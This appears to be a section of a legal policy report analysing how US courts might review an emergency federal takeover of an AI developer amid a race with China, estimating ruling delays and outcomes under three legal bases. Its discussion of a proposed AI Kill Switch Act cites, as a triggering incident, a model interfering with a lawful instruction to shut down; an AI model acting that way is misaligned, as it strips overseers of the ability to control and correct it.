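No court has ruled on an AI race emergency, so the last column of this table is an inference from older cases.

| Feature | Typical wartime case | AI race | Likely effect on judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | An attack or fighting that everyone can see | A forecast | Less deference, if they examine the danger at all |
| The end | A surrender or a withdrawal | No agreed finish line | Less patience with open-ended control |
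| The evidence | Mostly in the government's hands | Divided between the government and the developer | More deference about the rival, less about the developer |
| The challenger | A prisoner or a member of a minority | A rich company | An earlier and better-argued case |
| The right | Physical liberty | Property and speech | Payment for property, stronger protection for speech |
| Consent | Rare | Likely | No ruling |
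| Lasting harm | Years in custody | Copied models and scattered staff | More reason to act early, for either side |

The first two features help the developer less than they seem to. In the *Prize Cases*, the justices deferred about a war they could see for themselves, whereas judges could not observe an AI race that way. But "emergency" has no legal definition, so judges would probably still refuse to decide whether the race justified a declaration. Their doubts would be more likely to affect how they read the statute behind the measure. The lack of an end could also hurt the developer, because courts have often waited for calm before ruling against an executive, and a race might offer none until one side had won.

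The evidence is harder to classify. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and judged that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration. The public version of METR's report omits the evidence for its judgement about computing power, according to the Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026).

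A judge in an AI race case would face many such gaps. The government would know more about the rival state, from intelligence it could not show in open court. The developer would know more about its own models and could correct officials' mistakes, as Anthropic did in California, where the government dropped its claim that the company could remotely disable Claude. Judges should therefore defer more to the government on how close China is to AGI than on whether an American developer's security is poor.

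A forecast also does not determine how the government should respond. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI in 2027 that can replace the best human AI researchers, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast by the research group AI Futures Project. They warn that China could probably steal the method for training it, and they recommend pausing or slowing development and then seeking an international agreement. A president who feared losing the race might cite the same forecast to justify speeding up development. A judge could accept the forecast completely and still ask why federal managers were needed.

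A rich company can sue more easily than a prisoner like Yaser Hamdi, whom the government had cut off from the outside world. Anthropic sued ten days after Trump's February order against it. But wealth also makes the injury look less serious. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic partly because it saw only a limited financial risk to one company. The usual argument for protecting minorities who lack political influence also does not help a developer whose chief executive meets White House officials.

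Property claims usually lead to compensation. If Congress has authorised a seizure, the owner is entitled to payment but not to the return of the property. Speech claims could do more for a developer that had criticised the government, since a retaliatory order is unlawful even when a statute would otherwise permit it. But the evidence of retaliation against Anthropic was unusually good because officials had put their anger in writing, which future officials may be careful not to do.

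The harm to a developer could quickly become permanent. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run a copy. Weights that fill two terabytes would take about 27 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A judge could order officials to delete the copy but would have trouble confirming that they had. Staff would also be hard to restore, since researchers the government reassigned might quit or join a competitor.

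Judges would probably be more willing to temporarily block a government action that is hard to reverse, as they were with student debt relief. The government would reply that losing the lead in AI is also permanent. A judge could partly satisfy both sides by letting federal guards into a data center but forbidding them to copy anything.

### Would a ruling come in time?

The table shows how long courts took to rule in three disputes. The third column multiplies each delay by METR's estimate of 1.9 to convert it into months of progress at the pace before October 2025. The last column shows when a court would rule on a measure that began on January 1, 2027, if it took equally long.

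| Ruling | Days after the measure | Progress in months, at the old pace | Equivalent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, trial court | 22 | 1.4 | January 23, 2027 |
| Anthropic, temporary order in California | 27 | 1.7 | January 28, 2027 |
| Steel seizure, Supreme Court | 55 | 3.4 | February 25, 2027 |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | 206 | 12.9 | July 26, 2027 |
| Tariffs, Supreme Court | 381 | 23.8 | January 17, 2028 |

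Lifland and colleagues use several methods to predict when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. One gives a median of February 2027, a simple extrapolation gives July or September, and the slowest gives mid-2028. A court as fast as the one in the steel case would therefore rule at about the earliest of these dates, while a ruling as slow as the one on tariffs would come after most of them. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so by then the developer might already have built what the two countries were racing for.

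These dates could easily be wrong. The forecasters had published their previous estimates less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive of those put the chance of the current speed-up below 4%. The forecasters also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. METR's own figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard it assumed its test questions were, so the D.C. Circuit's delay would equal about 7 to 20 months of progress at the earlier pace. Even at the low end, the company would have trained and released new models while it waited.

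The usual defense of late rulings is that they restrain the government in the next crisis, but faster AI progress makes it less likely that the next crisis will resemble the last one. A 2028 ruling on who may control the first AGI might apply to little that happens afterward. Faster progress also means that a mistaken court order could do more damage than in a slower emergency, which is Posner and Vermeule's argument about delay. Judges could limit the risk by ruling quickly, as the Supreme Court did in the steel case.

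### One takeover, three legal bases

Suppose a president declares an AI race emergency on January 1, 2027, and sends federal managers into an American developer's data centers. The managers decide which projects get computing time and may copy the model weights. The developer sues at once and does not settle.

The estimates below are this report's own judgments, based on the earlier rulings. They cannot be precise, because *Youngstown* is the only close precedent.

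| Legal basis | Likely final result | Confidence | Time to a final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statute | The managers must leave | 85% | 2–4 months |
| Defense Production Act, read broadly | The managers must leave, but the government can demand computing time | 65% | 6–13 months |
| A new Act of Congress | The managers can stay, and the developer can seek payment | 85% | 6–18 months |

Without a statute authorizing a takeover, the president would cite the declaration and the powers of the office, as Truman did. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Youngstown*, during a war. Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state" predicts that courts would immediately block even a mandatory permit system for AI if it had no plausible statutory basis, and a physical takeover is more intrusive than a permit. The estimate is not higher because most of the justices in 1952 did not rule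 out every seizure without a statute. Government lawyers would say that Congress has never considered the takeover of an AI developer, whereas before Truman's seizure it had considered and rejected a power to seize industrial plants.

A trial judge would probably order the managers out within a month. There is about an even chance that they would leave then, because an appeals court could suspend the order, as one did on the day the steel companies first won. After a final defeat, the president would very likely withdraw the managers, as Truman returned the steel mills. But the government might keep whatever it had copied, and it could try again under a statute.

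A president's lawyers would probably choose to read an old statute, the Defense Production Act, broadly. The Act lets a president "allocate" materials, services and facilities for national defense, and the government could argue that assigning a data center's computers and sending people to supervise their use counts as allocation. Presidents of both parties have already stretched the Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes it as a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

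The developer has the better argument. Deciding who gets a company's output is different from running the company, and Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953, which suggests it no longer wanted presidents to take over facilities. Under the major questions doctrine, a court would require clear authorization for such a large step. But three of the justices who usually apply the doctrine refused to in the tariff case, where the president had cited a foreign threat. The government could make the same argument about an American company by citing a race with China. The three justices who dislike the doctrine would look to the ordinary meaning of "allocate", which might not favor the developer as clearly as the meaning of "regulate" favored the importers.

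Whatever happened to the managers, I think there is about an 80% chance that the government would keep the power to put its own work first in the queue for computing time, which is close to what the Act was written for. This power could hurt a developer badly if the government used it to take most of the developer's capacity.

Timing would matter more here than under the first scenario. Judges find it easier to leave a measure in place during an appeal when the government can point to a statute, as they did with the tariffs. Federal managers might therefore run the data centers for most of 2027 under a reading of the law that the Supreme Court later rejected. The pressure to settle would also be greatest here, because the company would be losing months of research and could not be sure of winning. Because a real developer would be free to settle, the chance of a final Supreme Court ruling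 is probably below 50%.

If Congress passed a new Act clearly authorising federal managers, the president would have the strongest legal position. Since 1937 the Supreme Court has rarely stopped an economic measure on which Congress and the president agreed. The developer could claim compensation, and perhaps a hearing. It could also argue that Congress had handed over too much power without guidance, and Justice Thomas's dissent in the tariff case might support that. None of these claims would be likely to remove the managers quickly.

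Congress might limit judicial review without abolishing it, as in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident, such as the model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down. It would not authorise federal managers, and fear of a foreign rival alone would not justify an order. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The developer could challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its being issued, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

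Most companies would comply with an emergency order first and sue later, because disobeying it during the case would be expensive. The bill allows fines of up to $20 million a day for violations, after notice and a hearing. A developer that disobeyed for 55 days, the length of the steel case, could owe $1.1 billion, and one that disobeyed for 206 days, the length of the D.C. Circuit case, could owe $4.1 billion.

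The bill would still give judges more to review than a bare declaration does. The secretary must find that a defined incident has happened, and the response must be proportionate to it. Courts have been more willing to enforce conditions like these than to decide whether an emergency exists. If Congress passed a law for an AI race that required only a declaration, a judge might have nothing to review except the payment.
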